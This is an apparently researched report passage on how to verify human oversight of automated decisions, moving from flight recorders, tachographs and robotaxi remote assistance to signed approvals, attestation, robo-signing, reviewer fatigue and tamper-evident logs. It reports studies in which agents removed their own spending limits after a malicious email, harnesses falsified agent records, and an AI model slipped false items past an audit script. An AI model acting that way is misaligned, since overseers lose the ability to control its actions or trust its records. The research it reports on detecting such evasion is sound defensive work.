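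A similar total for loan refusals would reveal the most about individual lenders in a small market. If there were only two lenders, A could subtract its own figures from the total to learn what B had reported. If there were fifty, A would learn how common automation was but not which rivals had broken their promise, so it could not target them in retaliation.

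## What do flight and vehicle recorders reveal about who was in control?

On a futures exchange, the trader's side labels orders as manual or automated. An airliner's recorder takes the autopilot's status from the aircraft itself, without relying on the pilots to report it. Some cars and most heavy trucks also carry recorders that collect evidence automatically. This evidence is harder to trust when the vehicle's owner gains from a false record, as a truck operator can.

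### How flight recorders work

One of an airliner's two recorders, the flight data recorder, keeps at least the last 25 hours of readings from the aircraft's sensors and systems. US rules for newer airliners list more than 80 kinds of reading and set how often the recorder must take each one, such as eight times a second for vertical acceleration and once a second for the autopilot's status.

A flight recorder stores whether the autopilot is on and which mode it is in, such as holding an altitude. It also stores the positions of the pilots' controls and the movable surfaces on the wings and tail. On many aircraft the autopilot moves the pilots' controls too, so newer recorders store the force the pilots apply. An investigator can usually work out from these readings, second by second, whether a person or the autopilot was flying.

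The cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' conversation and other sounds that might help explain an accident, according to Associated Press (2024). It can reveal what the pilots thought was happening, which matters for human oversight. When an Asiana Airlines jet landed short of the runway in San Francisco in 2013, its automatic throttle had stopped controlling its speed. The data recorder showed this, but investigators needed the voice recording and interviews to judge whether the crew had realised it, and they concluded that the crew had not.

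Both recorders keep their memory in an armoured, insulated case, usually near the tail. The case must withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C and the pressure 6,000 metres under the sea.

After an accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reads the recorders. This federal agency is independent of the airlines and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB may publish a transcript of the relevant conversation but not the audio, and the FAA may not use a voice recording to fine pilots or suspend their licences.

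Investigators can trust the recorders partly because the FAA has to approve each type of installation and airlines have to test the equipment regularly. They can also compare the readings with the wreckage, radar tracks and air traffic control recordings, and a falsified recording would have to match all of these. Stopping a recorder is easier than falsifying its data. Both recorders on SilkAir flight 185 stopped a few minutes before it crashed in Indonesia in 1997. US investigators thought someone had probably disconnected the voice recorder on purpose, but the Indonesian investigation could not determine why the aircraft crashed.

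### The lost recording of Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off, and the crew made an emergency landing. The cockpit voice recorder stored only the last two hours of sound, and it kept running on the ground because nobody pulled the circuit breaker to cut its power. A maintenance team went to fetch it "right at about the two-hour mark", the NTSB's chair said in Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024), but the recording of the emergency had already been overwritten. The data recorder still showed what the aircraft had done, but investigators lost evidence of how the crew had understood and handled the emergency.

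At the time, Europe already required 25 hours of sound recording on aircraft built after 2021, according to Carrier Management (2024). The NTSB had asked for the same in 2018, for both existing and new aircraft. Its *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* describes another investigation in 2024, at New York's Kennedy airport, that lost relevant audio. In its final report on flight 1282, the NTSB (2025) also called for airlines to adopt effective procedures for saving recordings.

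In February 2026, the United States adopted a rule requiring new aircraft to carry cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of audio. FAA guidance applies the rule to airliners built since 16 May 2025 and to certain other aircraft built from February 2027. Airlines keep aircraft for decades, but according to PolicyRisk's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a 2024 law requires them to refit many older ones by 2030.

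### Cars that record who was driving

UN Regulation 157 requires the closest existing device to a recorder of human control. The regulation covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. While the system is active, it drives the car in place of the driver, according to MarkLines' copy of the regulation. The driver must be ready to take over when the system prompts them to.

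Each car must have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which makes an entry when any of these events occurs:

- The driver activates the system.
- The driver deactivates it, with the off switch or by steering, braking or accelerating.
- The system requests a takeover, for example because the motorway is ending, something has failed or the driver appears to be unavailable.
- The system reduces or suppresses the driver's input.
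- An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends.
- The system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop because the driver has not taken over.
- The car detects a collision.
- The system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

A later version of the regulation adds lane changes. Each entry has a date, a time to the nearest second and, where relevant, a reason. If the system requests a takeover at 08:14:05 and the driver steers at 08:14:09, the record shows that the driver took four seconds to respond, a level of detail that few decision logs provide.

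However, the recorder shows little about the driver between events. A driver who took over after four seconds may have grabbed the wheel without looking at the road. The regulation also does not apply to driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise constantly. A record of human oversight would arguably be more useful for those systems.

OICA, the international carmakers' association, complained in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that the regulation has no common rules on how the data are made available and retrieved. Some countries wanted the recorder to store the car's location, which the regulation does not require. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* requires manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps them.

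Newer UN guidance would fill some of the gaps. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* requires the recorder to also note when a car leaves the conditions its system was designed for, and to store a continuous series of measurements and sensor information around a collision. By 2026 UN negotiators had moved this guidance into a broader regulation on automated driving, and Sweden had asked whether they would update Regulation 157 to match.

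### Truck owners who gain from a false record

The tachograph, which records how long a truck driver drives and rests, is a better guide to how lender B might behave. EU rules generally limit a driver to nine hours of driving a day and require a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. An operator that hides an extra hour can deliver sooner and charge less than rivals that follow the rules. In a digital tachograph, a gearbox sensor signals a unit in the cab, which records the truck's movement under the driver's personal card.

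A European Commission (2011) assessment identified four main weaknesses in tachographs: seals did not reliably reveal tampering, the encryption was vulnerable, drivers misused cards, and some of the workshops that install and calibrate the devices were fraudulent or negligent. A driver who borrows a colleague's card can make one long day look like two short ones, much as a loan officer's shared login could make one person's approvals look like the work of several. Workshops are a weakness because truck operators pay them, so official approval provides less assurance here than in aviation, where an independent investigator may later examine the equipment.

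Nobody knows how common tachograph fraud is. In a report on the years before 2019, summarised by the European Parliament, recording-equipment offences made up 11% of all detected offences, up from 10% in the previous report. Manipulation was also rising relative to other roadside offences. But both increases could be due to inspectors getting better at detecting fraud.

Inspectors stopped 3,564,138 vehicles at the roadside in 2021–2022, 13% fewer than in the previous two years, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)405* (2024). They must also visit operators' premises, where they can compare tachograph records with fuel receipts and delivery notes. Only eight member states achieved the required balance between roadside and premises checks.

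The EU responded with the smart tachograph, which became compulsory in new trucks in June 2019. It uses satellite positioning, so its data clearly conflict if a truck changes location while the gearbox sensor registers no movement. According to a Council of the EU document, the second version also records border crossings automatically, as well as the truck's position when it loads or unloads. Trucks on international routes had to replace the first version by 18 August 2025, and vans over 2.5 tonnes on such routes needed the second version from 1 July 2026, according to EU Reporter.

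Officers can also read certain warnings by radio as a truck passes, including a break in the power supply or a conflict between the sensors. These warnings can't lead to an automatic fine, but they help officers decide which trucks to stop. Suppose 2% of all trucks have a manipulated tachograph, and 20% of trucks with warnings do. If officers stop 20 trucks at random, the chance that at least one has a manipulated tachograph is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If they stop 20 trucks with warnings, the chance is about 99%. Officers still need some random stops to catch fraud that triggers no warning.

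### Remote workers who help driverless cars

A lender that has promised human oversight has reason to exaggerate the part people play, while a company that sells driverless transport has reason to understate it. When a driverless car encounters something unusual, such as a blocked road, it can send a query to a remote worker, who answers it or suggests a path.

At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed that some of its remote workers were in the Philippines. "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles," he said (SFist, *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines*, 2026). Senator Edward Markey had written to seven companies the day before, and Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, was among the first to reply. All seven said that the vehicle normally remains in control and can reject unsafe advice,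 but Tesla also lets staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

In a school bus incident in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car's software did all the steering and braking, but the decision to pass the bus depended on a remote worker's judgement. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. On 12 January 2026, the car, with nobody inside, stopped for a bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

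Regulation 157's list of events has no entry for help from remote workers, because the regulation was written for cars with the human driver inside. The companies keep their own records. Aurora records each session from the moment a worker opens the software, and the record is linked to that worker's ID. May Mobility adds workers' proposals to the vehicle's log and records the workers' screens. Waymo logs every interaction, and in 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, including whether the work counted as assistance or as remote driving.

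All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote workers intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo argued in its letter that the figures would give competitors insight into its engineering progress. May Mobility wrote that companies do not measure assistance in a standard way, so its numbers could mislead. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but it gave no total, so these percentages do not show whether its cars need less help.

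Waymo did provide enough information to calculate a rough upper limit on human involvement. About 70 remote workers are on duty at any time, which makes 11,760 hours a week for more than 400,000 weekly trips. That is an average of at most 1.8 minutes per trip, including waiting time, which is consistent with anything from hardly any help to ten ten-second answers on every trip. Waymo also says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a worker answers, so a count of requests would overstate human involvement.

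California used to require companies testing autonomous cars to report every time a car's autonomous mode ended, even if a test driver had taken over only as a precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the state dropped this requirement in 2026 because the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report a test driver's takeover only when it follows a relevant system failure. The change makes sense for a safety regulator, but it removes a rough count of human interventions, which was one of the few public measures of how much driverless cars depended on people.

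### Rare accidents and routine decisions

Proposals for recorders in weapons and AI agents are often modeled on the flight recorder. But flight recorders are informative partly because accidents are rare enough for investigators to study each one at length. The NTSB took almost 18 months to finish its report on flight 1282, far longer than any regulator could spend on a refused loan. Investigators also know which recording to save after a crash, whereas nothing draws attention to a rubber-stamped loan refusal. By the time the applicant complains, the lender may have deleted the log.

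For routine flights, airlines instead use software to compare each flight's data with set limits, such as a maximum speed on approach, and analysts study the exceptions. European airlines must do this for their larger aircraft. American airlines do it voluntarily, and the FAA has agreed not to use data from approved programmes to punish them or their pilots, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

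Lenders could monitor refusals in much the same way. Software could flag an officer who approves most refusals in under two minutes, or who never departs from the program's proposal. A regulator would have to set the limits, since B would choose limits its single officer could meet. The regulator could also promise not to punish individual officers, who might otherwise leave files open on their screens to appear thorough. The FAA extends that promise to airlines, but the regulator could not extend it to the lender, because B would then save nine officers' wages without risking a fine.

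## Can a signed approval prove that a person decided?

Software can flag loan officers who approve refusals too quickly, but it needs accurate names and times, and lender B could falsify both in its own log. Cryptographic signatures make falsification much harder. With the right hardware, B could prove to an outsider that a person approved a particular refusal, but not that the person read the application.

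### From a key to a signed decision

Suppose each loan officer carries a device containing a private key, a secret number that never leaves it. The device uses the key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. A valid signature shows that this device signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. Lender A could check this without trusting B or a regulator, but the signature doesn't show who was holding the device. Someone must also record which key belongs to which officer, and if B does this itself, it could register ten officers and give all ten devices to one person.

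A check on the user narrows this gap. Security keys that follow the FIDO2 standards, which include WebAuthn for websites, can require a touch before they sign, and a service can also ask for a PIN or a fingerprint. A touch is evidence that someone was present, while a fingerprint is also evidence of who it was. A PIN is weaker evidence of identity because an officer can tell it to a colleague. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can also hand over the device, and that only a biometric check on every approval would prevent this.

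The signature must also belong to one decision. In an ordinary login, the device signs a random value that has nothing to do with any loan. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built an approval system for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as sending email or making payments. In simplified form, their system computes

h = H(action)

c = H(h, approval number, nonce)

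and the user's phone signs c. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that changes completely if one character of the text changes. The nonce is a random value that the system uses only once. For a lender, the action would include the application number, the decision and the reasons. A signature on the refusal of application 217 would then not fit application 218, and nobody could use it twice. European payment rules already require a similar link between the code that approves an online payment and the amount and payee.

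Even so, an officer could sign the refusal of application 218 while looking at 217, because most security keys have no screen and the officer sees only what the computer displays. Kodathala and colleagues showed this problem with an agent that added a hidden recipient to an email. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the email when the agent wrote the description on the approval screen, but all 15 refused when trusted software generated the description from the email itself. The experiment included no people, but a person who sees a false description has no better chance of noticing the extra recipient.

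If neither the agent nor the lender can alter the display, a signature is good evidence that the officer's device showed the action before the officer approved it. Whether the officer understood it depends partly on what the display contains. "Refuse application 218" is accurate but does not help the officer understand the decision. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw one-line computer command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do.

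Timestamps add evidence about how long the officer had to decide. An outside service can sign the hash of an approval together with the current time, which proves that the approval existed by then. The service can also supply the nonce, which proves that the approval did not exist before the nonce was sent. If the nonce goes out at 10:00:00 and the signature comes back at 10:01:12, the device signed during those 72 seconds. If the system also keeps the application closed until the nonce goes out, the officer had at most 72 seconds to read it. A longer interval proves less, because the officer may have spent it doing something else.

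### Proving which program ran

The officer's screen runs on software that B controls. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program that was. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure:

1. A protected area of a computer loads the program and computes a hash of its code, called a measurement.
2. The program receives an input and produces an output.
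3. The hardware platform signs a document that contains the measurement and a hash of the input and output.
4. The outsider checks the signature with the platform's public key, and compares the measurement with one computed from the published code.

Jin and colleagues altered the program in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the output in another 100. The checks detected every change. Their system took 25% to 38% longer to respond than an ordinary one and needed a server that cost about 18 times as much per hour.

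B could use attestation to prove that its review screen opens one application at a time and hides the program's recommendation until the officer has entered a view. B could do this without revealing its scoring model, because a published program can run a private one inside the protected area. The proof would cover only refusals that passed through this screen, not those that B never sent for approval.

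Attestation also doesn't show whether the program works well. Jin and colleagues proved that a safety filter had run, but in their tests it caught only 54% of unsafe content. The outsider must also trust the chip maker or cloud company that signs the document.

### What current systems and proposals offer

Few AI agents come with anything this strong. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software on which developers build agents, and judged from their interfaces that none produces an approval record a third party can verify. The runtimes that have an approval step store the result as an unsigned value, which anyone with access to the record could have written. The team could test eight setups to see whether an approval stayed attached to the approved action. Three passed, one passed partly and four allowed the action to change after approval. A careful developer could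 close several of these gaps. The audit did not cover proprietary products such as Claude Code and Cursor.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that an agent can bypass human approval if it controls a computer that everything the person sees and sends passes through, because it can then imitate the person. Approval needs a trusted device outside the agent's reach, with protected links to the person and to the service that carries out the action. In one of their experiments, the service emailed an approval code to an inbox that the agent could read. After reading a malicious message, agents built on seven of ten models removed their own spending limit in at least one of 50 attempts.

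Their weaker standard protects an honest person from a dishonest agent. The stronger one also holds when the person wants the agent to approve on their behalf, so a lender's rival should want that one. An ordinary FIDO2 security key meets neither standard because it has no display. The team's own app meets the stronger standard on Android phones and on Ledger hardware wallets, which are small devices that store cryptocurrency keys. It also meets that standard on iPhones, but only if nobody has tampered with the operating system.

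B could still comply by paying one person to press the button 400 times a day. Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly exclude rubber-stamping from their analysis.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes relying less on any one signature. An agent that wants to take a high-risk action must collect signed statements from several independent sources, each tied to that action and valid only for a short time. A separate system checks the statements against fixed rules and refuses the action by default. For example, before an agent could prescribe a controlled drug, separate sources would have to confirm the patient's record, the absence of dangerous drug interactions and the prescriber's licence.

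A lender could require a credit bureau to sign that it had supplied a report and an employer to sign a statement of the applicant's income, in addition to the officer's approval. This would make it harder to refuse someone on invented facts. But a signature proves only that a source made a statement, as Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, and the officer could still sign without reading the file. Collecting several statements for each action may also be too burdensome for routine decisions made in large numbers.

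### Genuine signatures on unread documents

After the housing crash of 2007, American banks worked at the same pace as B's officer, who has 72 seconds for each refusal. Before a bank could repossess a home, many states required an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone who knew the facts of the debt. The Wall Street Journal (2012) reported a government inspector's finding that an employee of the lender Ally "routinely" signed 400 affidavits a day without reviewing the supporting documents, which is 72 seconds each in an eight-hour day. National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans* reports that Bank of America expected its staff to process as many as 50 documents an hour, the same pace.

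Ally replied, "We regret that possible procedural deficiencies with respect to certain affidavits occurred." Citi, whose employees signed 60 to 200 documents a day, said it had started improving its practices on its own initiative in 2009. National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010) includes an earlier statement by GMAC, Ally's mortgage company, which said it began foreclosure only after many months of missed payments.

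GMAC's defence was partly true. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) covered 14 companies that handled more than two-thirds of American mortgages. It found that people who signed affidavits often had not checked them, but that the borrowers in the sampled files were seriously behind on their payments. In a limited number of cases the foreclosure should not have gone ahead, such as when the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy. Decisions that people sign without checking can therefore be mostly correct, so a low error rate is poor evidence that anyone read the files.

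A cryptographic signature would not have exposed Ally's employee, who did sign. A fingerprint check might have done better than the notaries, who were supposed to witness the signatures. According to Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit*, they did not always do so, and routinely notarised hundreds of documents a day. The regulators discovered the unchecked affidavits mainly by interviewing staff and reading the companies' self-assessments.

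Two more recent cases involve software that proposes the decision. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on PXDX, a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to find claims where the treatment did not match the diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payments for common, inexpensive treatments and denied nobody care, because the reviews took place after treatment.

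In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. An intelligence officer told them that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and others said they mainly checked that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. A log of the reviews would settle the matter, but outsiders do not have one.

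### How often reviewers catch a bad proposal

Users of Claude Code, an AI tool for writing software, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they do not simply agree to everything. They may look harder at plans because there are fewer of them and each one matters more.

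Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing human approval with that check. The testers might have taken more care with their own projects, but they knew that someone was evaluating them. The decline during a session suggests that an officer with 400 files may also miss more problems in the later ones.

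In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action individually let through about 40% of those seven. Another group could set rules in advance to allow a type of action, forbid it or ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and let through about 60% of the seven, nearly always by approving the action when asked. Some people may have approved the extra actions because they liked them, rather than because they weren't paying attention.

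In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they grew less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when rushed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe if each request tires the reviewer, though it used a model and did not test real reviewers. One officer might catch more errors by studying the 40 most doubtful refusals than by glancing at all 400. But the program would then decide the other 360 alone, which the lenders have promised not to allow.

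### Minimum review times and override rates

A regulator could forbid officers to approve a refusal until the file has been open for 12 minutes. B's officer could get round this by opening ten files at once, and all 400 would then show 12 minutes of review. If the software allows each officer only one open file, B must employ ten people, as A does. This removes most of B's reason to cheat, because B pays for the officers' time whether or not they read the files.

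B could still save money by hiring people who can't judge a loan. Wells Fargo staffed one foreclosure office with a former pizza restaurant worker, a department store cashier and a factory worker, according to National Mortgage News. A minimum time therefore also needs a rule on qualifications. Inspectors should also ask for staff performance targets, since a target of 50 documents an hour is strong evidence that the employer doesn't expect careful review.

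The override rate is the share of proposals that reviewers change. After the SCHUFA ruling, European lenders have a reason to collect it, but a careful reviewer's rate is easy to imitate. Suppose B's program wrongly refuses 2% of the 400, or eight people a day. A careful officer who finds and reverses those eight has a 2% override rate, but so does a careless one who reverses eight refusals at random and corrects a wrong refusal only about once every six days. B could also make the program propose a few refusals that B expects the officer to reverse. An inspector would learn more by having someone else decide a sample of the files again without seeing the first result.

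### Planted cases

Zhu and Cai argue that tests of oversight should measure whether people detect problems and intervene well. An inspector can test this directly by planting an application that the program has wrongly refused and seeing whether the officer notices. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Anthropic's experiment was also a test of this kind.

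Testing an officer with ten planted cases reveals much more than testing with one. Suppose an officer must catch at least seven of the ten to pass. An officer who catches 90% of planted cases would pass about 99% of the time, while one who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would pass less than once in 10,000 tests. Requiring all ten would be too strict, because the officer who catches 90% would fail about two times in three.

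The inspector must keep the planted cases secret from both B and the officer. If B recognised them, for example because an invented applicant has no credit history, it could warn the officer or send those files to someone more careful. Real applications with one altered fact would be harder to spot. The errors must also vary, or officers will learn to look for one kind and ignore the rest. The inspector must intercept the result so that no real applicant receives a refusal because of a test.

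### Asking people to explain their work

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an oral examination for staff at AI companies. An independent auditor chooses a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it without telling the people responsible. Those people then get short notice of a meeting where they must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers.

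At least one person on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, though nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody knows. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything.

The number of audits needed follows from the sampling formula used earlier for loan refusals. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits would find at least one failure with a probability of 1 − 0.75^17, or about 99%. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to reach the same probability. If a quarter would fail but auditors recognised only half of the failures, it would take 35.

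Bodkin and colleagues expect some teams to cram before the meeting, rehearse answers or have AI supply them. Short notice and unplanned follow-up questions make this harder. The company chooses who attends, so it could send the people who explain the work best. Auditors can compare the attendance list with the project's history and call in others. The audits would miss secret projects, and auditors who depend on the company for fees or access may hesitate to fail it.

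The prospect of an audit may make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. But nobody has tried comprehension audits in practice, and the grading rules still need testing. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot at a leading AI company, in which failing an audit would not force the company to stop work.

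A lender would need a different kind of audit. An AI researcher may spend weeks on one project, but even A's officers decide 40 refusals a day and could not be expected to remember last month's. An experienced officer could also read an old file for the first time during the meeting and still explain it well. The auditor would have to arrive unannounced, choose a refusal from the past hour and ask for the reasons before the officer could look at the file again. A's officer would have made about five decisions in that hour, and B's 50.

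## Can a firm prove that its log leaves nothing out?

Signed approvals, planted cases and surprise questions test only the refusals that reach a loan officer. Suppose lender B lets its program make 20 of the day's 400 refusals without sending the files to anyone or writing a log entry. The log is then incomplete, even if its records of the other 380 are faultless. Firms often answer doubts about a log with cryptographic proof that nobody has altered it, but this proves the log's integrity, not that it includes every refusal.

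### Sealing a log

Suppose B's log for one morning has three entries, the refusals of applications 217, 218 and 219. Using a hash function H, as in the signing system described earlier, B computes

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

This is a hash chain. If B later changes the officer's name in entry 1, h₁ changes, and so do h₂ and h₃. But B runs the log and could recompute all three. The chain reveals the change only if someone else already holds a copy of the original h₃, known as a checkpoint. B could deposit a new checkpoint every hour with a regulator, a timestamping service or a public blockchain.

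A Merkle tree also lets B prove that one entry is in the log without showing the others. B hashes each of the three entries to get a, b and c, combines the first two into d = H(a, b), and deposits the root, H(d, c). Anyone who has entry 2, a and c can recompute the root and compare it with the deposited one. With 400 entries, the checker needs at most nine hashes besides the entry itself.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these layers on a simulated log of 10,000 actions by an AI agent. When they edited entries at ten positions, a hash chain alone exposed nine of the edits. It missed the edit to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. Merkle trees exposed all ten. Only outside checkpoints exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and could show one to the regulator and the other to a rival.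 The checkpoints cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a low-cost blockchain.

None of this reveals a refusal that B never logged. If the program also refused application 220 and B wrote no entry, h₁, h₂ and h₃ would be the same and every check would succeed. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. But a checkpoint does stop B from adding a backdated entry for 220 once the applicant complains.

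### Two histories with the same log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better cryptography would not close this gap. The proof compares two possible histories that produce the same log. In the first, B refused two applicants, an officer approved both refusals, and both are in the log. In the second, B's program also refused a third applicant without an officer's approval, and B left that refusal out of the log.

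An inspector who applies a fixed rule to this log must therefore reach the same verdict for both histories. But the claim that an officer approved every refusal is true in the first history and false in the second. Confirming it would be wrong in the second and rejecting it would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never errs can only return "undecidable". Zhao's model assumes that the firm may omit actions but never invents them, and that outside record-keepers are accurate. Dropping either assumption would only make the claim harder to confirm.

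The claim that an officer approved every refusal is much easier to refute than to confirm. One authentic record of a refusal that no officer approved is enough to refute it, even if many other records are missing. Confirming it requires evidence that covers every refusal.

Zhao illustrates the difference with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The firm's mail gateway, a server that all outgoing mail must pass through, recorded one email that has no entry in a complete log of approvals, which is enough to contradict the claim. The gateway also recorded four emails with attachments, while the agent's own log, signed and valid, lists three. The extra email alone doesn't prove that the agent's log left something out, because a person may have sent it from the same account.

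According to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a missing field can make a claim as impossible to settle as a missing entry can. If B's log has no field for who made each decision, even a million entries would not show whether a person did. Zhao therefore recommends agreeing in advance on the exact claim, the period, the records that would settle it and who writes each of them, none of which "Our logs are tamper-proof" specifies.

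### What happened when researchers falsified records

An AI agent's harness is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. It usually also writes the record of what the agent did, much like a lender that keeps its own log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the running software wrote it. The other thirteen kept no such log.

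Researchers added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had hashed each false record as it would a true one.

A careful reader might still notice that a record has been altered. To test this, Dai and colleagues removed, changed or added one item in copies of 115 records, then asked three AI models and a panel of people to identify the altered records.

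| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Clean records judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude was best at telling altered records from clean ones, but it missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more, but only by also flagging two in five clean records. Companies have released stronger models since, but even a perfect reader can't spot an omission that leaves the rest of the record consistent.

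Dai and colleagues got far better results by keeping a second record, a ledger outside the harness. It captured activity at two points the harness could not avoid, where it exchanged messages with the model and where it started programs or changed files. A script compared the ledger with the harness's own record, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a change.

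The researchers fixed the rules before making 84 new runs, and the script detected 64 of 66 alterations. Its checks for inventions and changes flagged none of the 84 untampered records, but its check for omissions flagged 15. Those 15 flags were correct, because a widely used harness called SWE-agent had been dropping some of the model's requests from its records. A gap in B's log could likewise be an accident, so an inspector who finds one still has to establish its cause.

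An AI model that knew the rules got 35 false items past the comparison script by repeating genuine sentences from the same record. After a one-line fix, all 50 of its new attempts failed. In another test, the harness sent the model the same false claim that it put in the record, so the ledger's copy of their messages contained it too. The ledger of programs still exposed the false claim in all 11 runs that contained one, because it showed that a test reported as passed had failed.

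Whoever runs the ledger could also rewrite it. To check for this, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 messages sent to the model in the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and longer, messier work may be harder to reconcile.

### Where a second record could come from

For a lender, the closest equivalent to that ledger would be a gateway that every refusal must pass through. An outside mail service could require an officer's signed approval with each refusal letter and keep its own count of letters. It could also number each application on arrival. At the end of the day, all 1,000 numbers would need an outcome, so it would be easy to spot 20 without one. The weakness is that B could bypass the service by sending some letters from another address.

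A gateway can also lose records by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that decides whether an AI agent may take an action. It stores the decision before it answers, and gives no permission if it can't store it. Shaw crashed, froze or cut off parts of the system in 13 ways, over 70 runs and almost 156,000 requests. Every decision that reached the agent's side was in the record. With a weaker setting that confirmed storage before the data had reached the disk, crashes lost seven decisions, and the hash chain still passed verification.

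The record also contained thousands of decisions that arrived too late or not at all, so it listed what the system had decided rather than what the agent had done. On a laptop, the system could handle about 58 decisions a second for one customer, enough for B's 400 refusals in seven seconds. But Shaw assumes that every action goes through the system, and the product's default setting lets the agent act when it gets no answer.

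The recipient of an action can also keep a record of it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each online service an agent uses sign a receipt for what it received, encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The agent could not forge a receipt because it would not have the service's key. Figuera concedes that an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, that a service could collude with the agent's operator, and that the public log might not return every receipt. No service had adopted the scheme when Figuera described it in May 2026.

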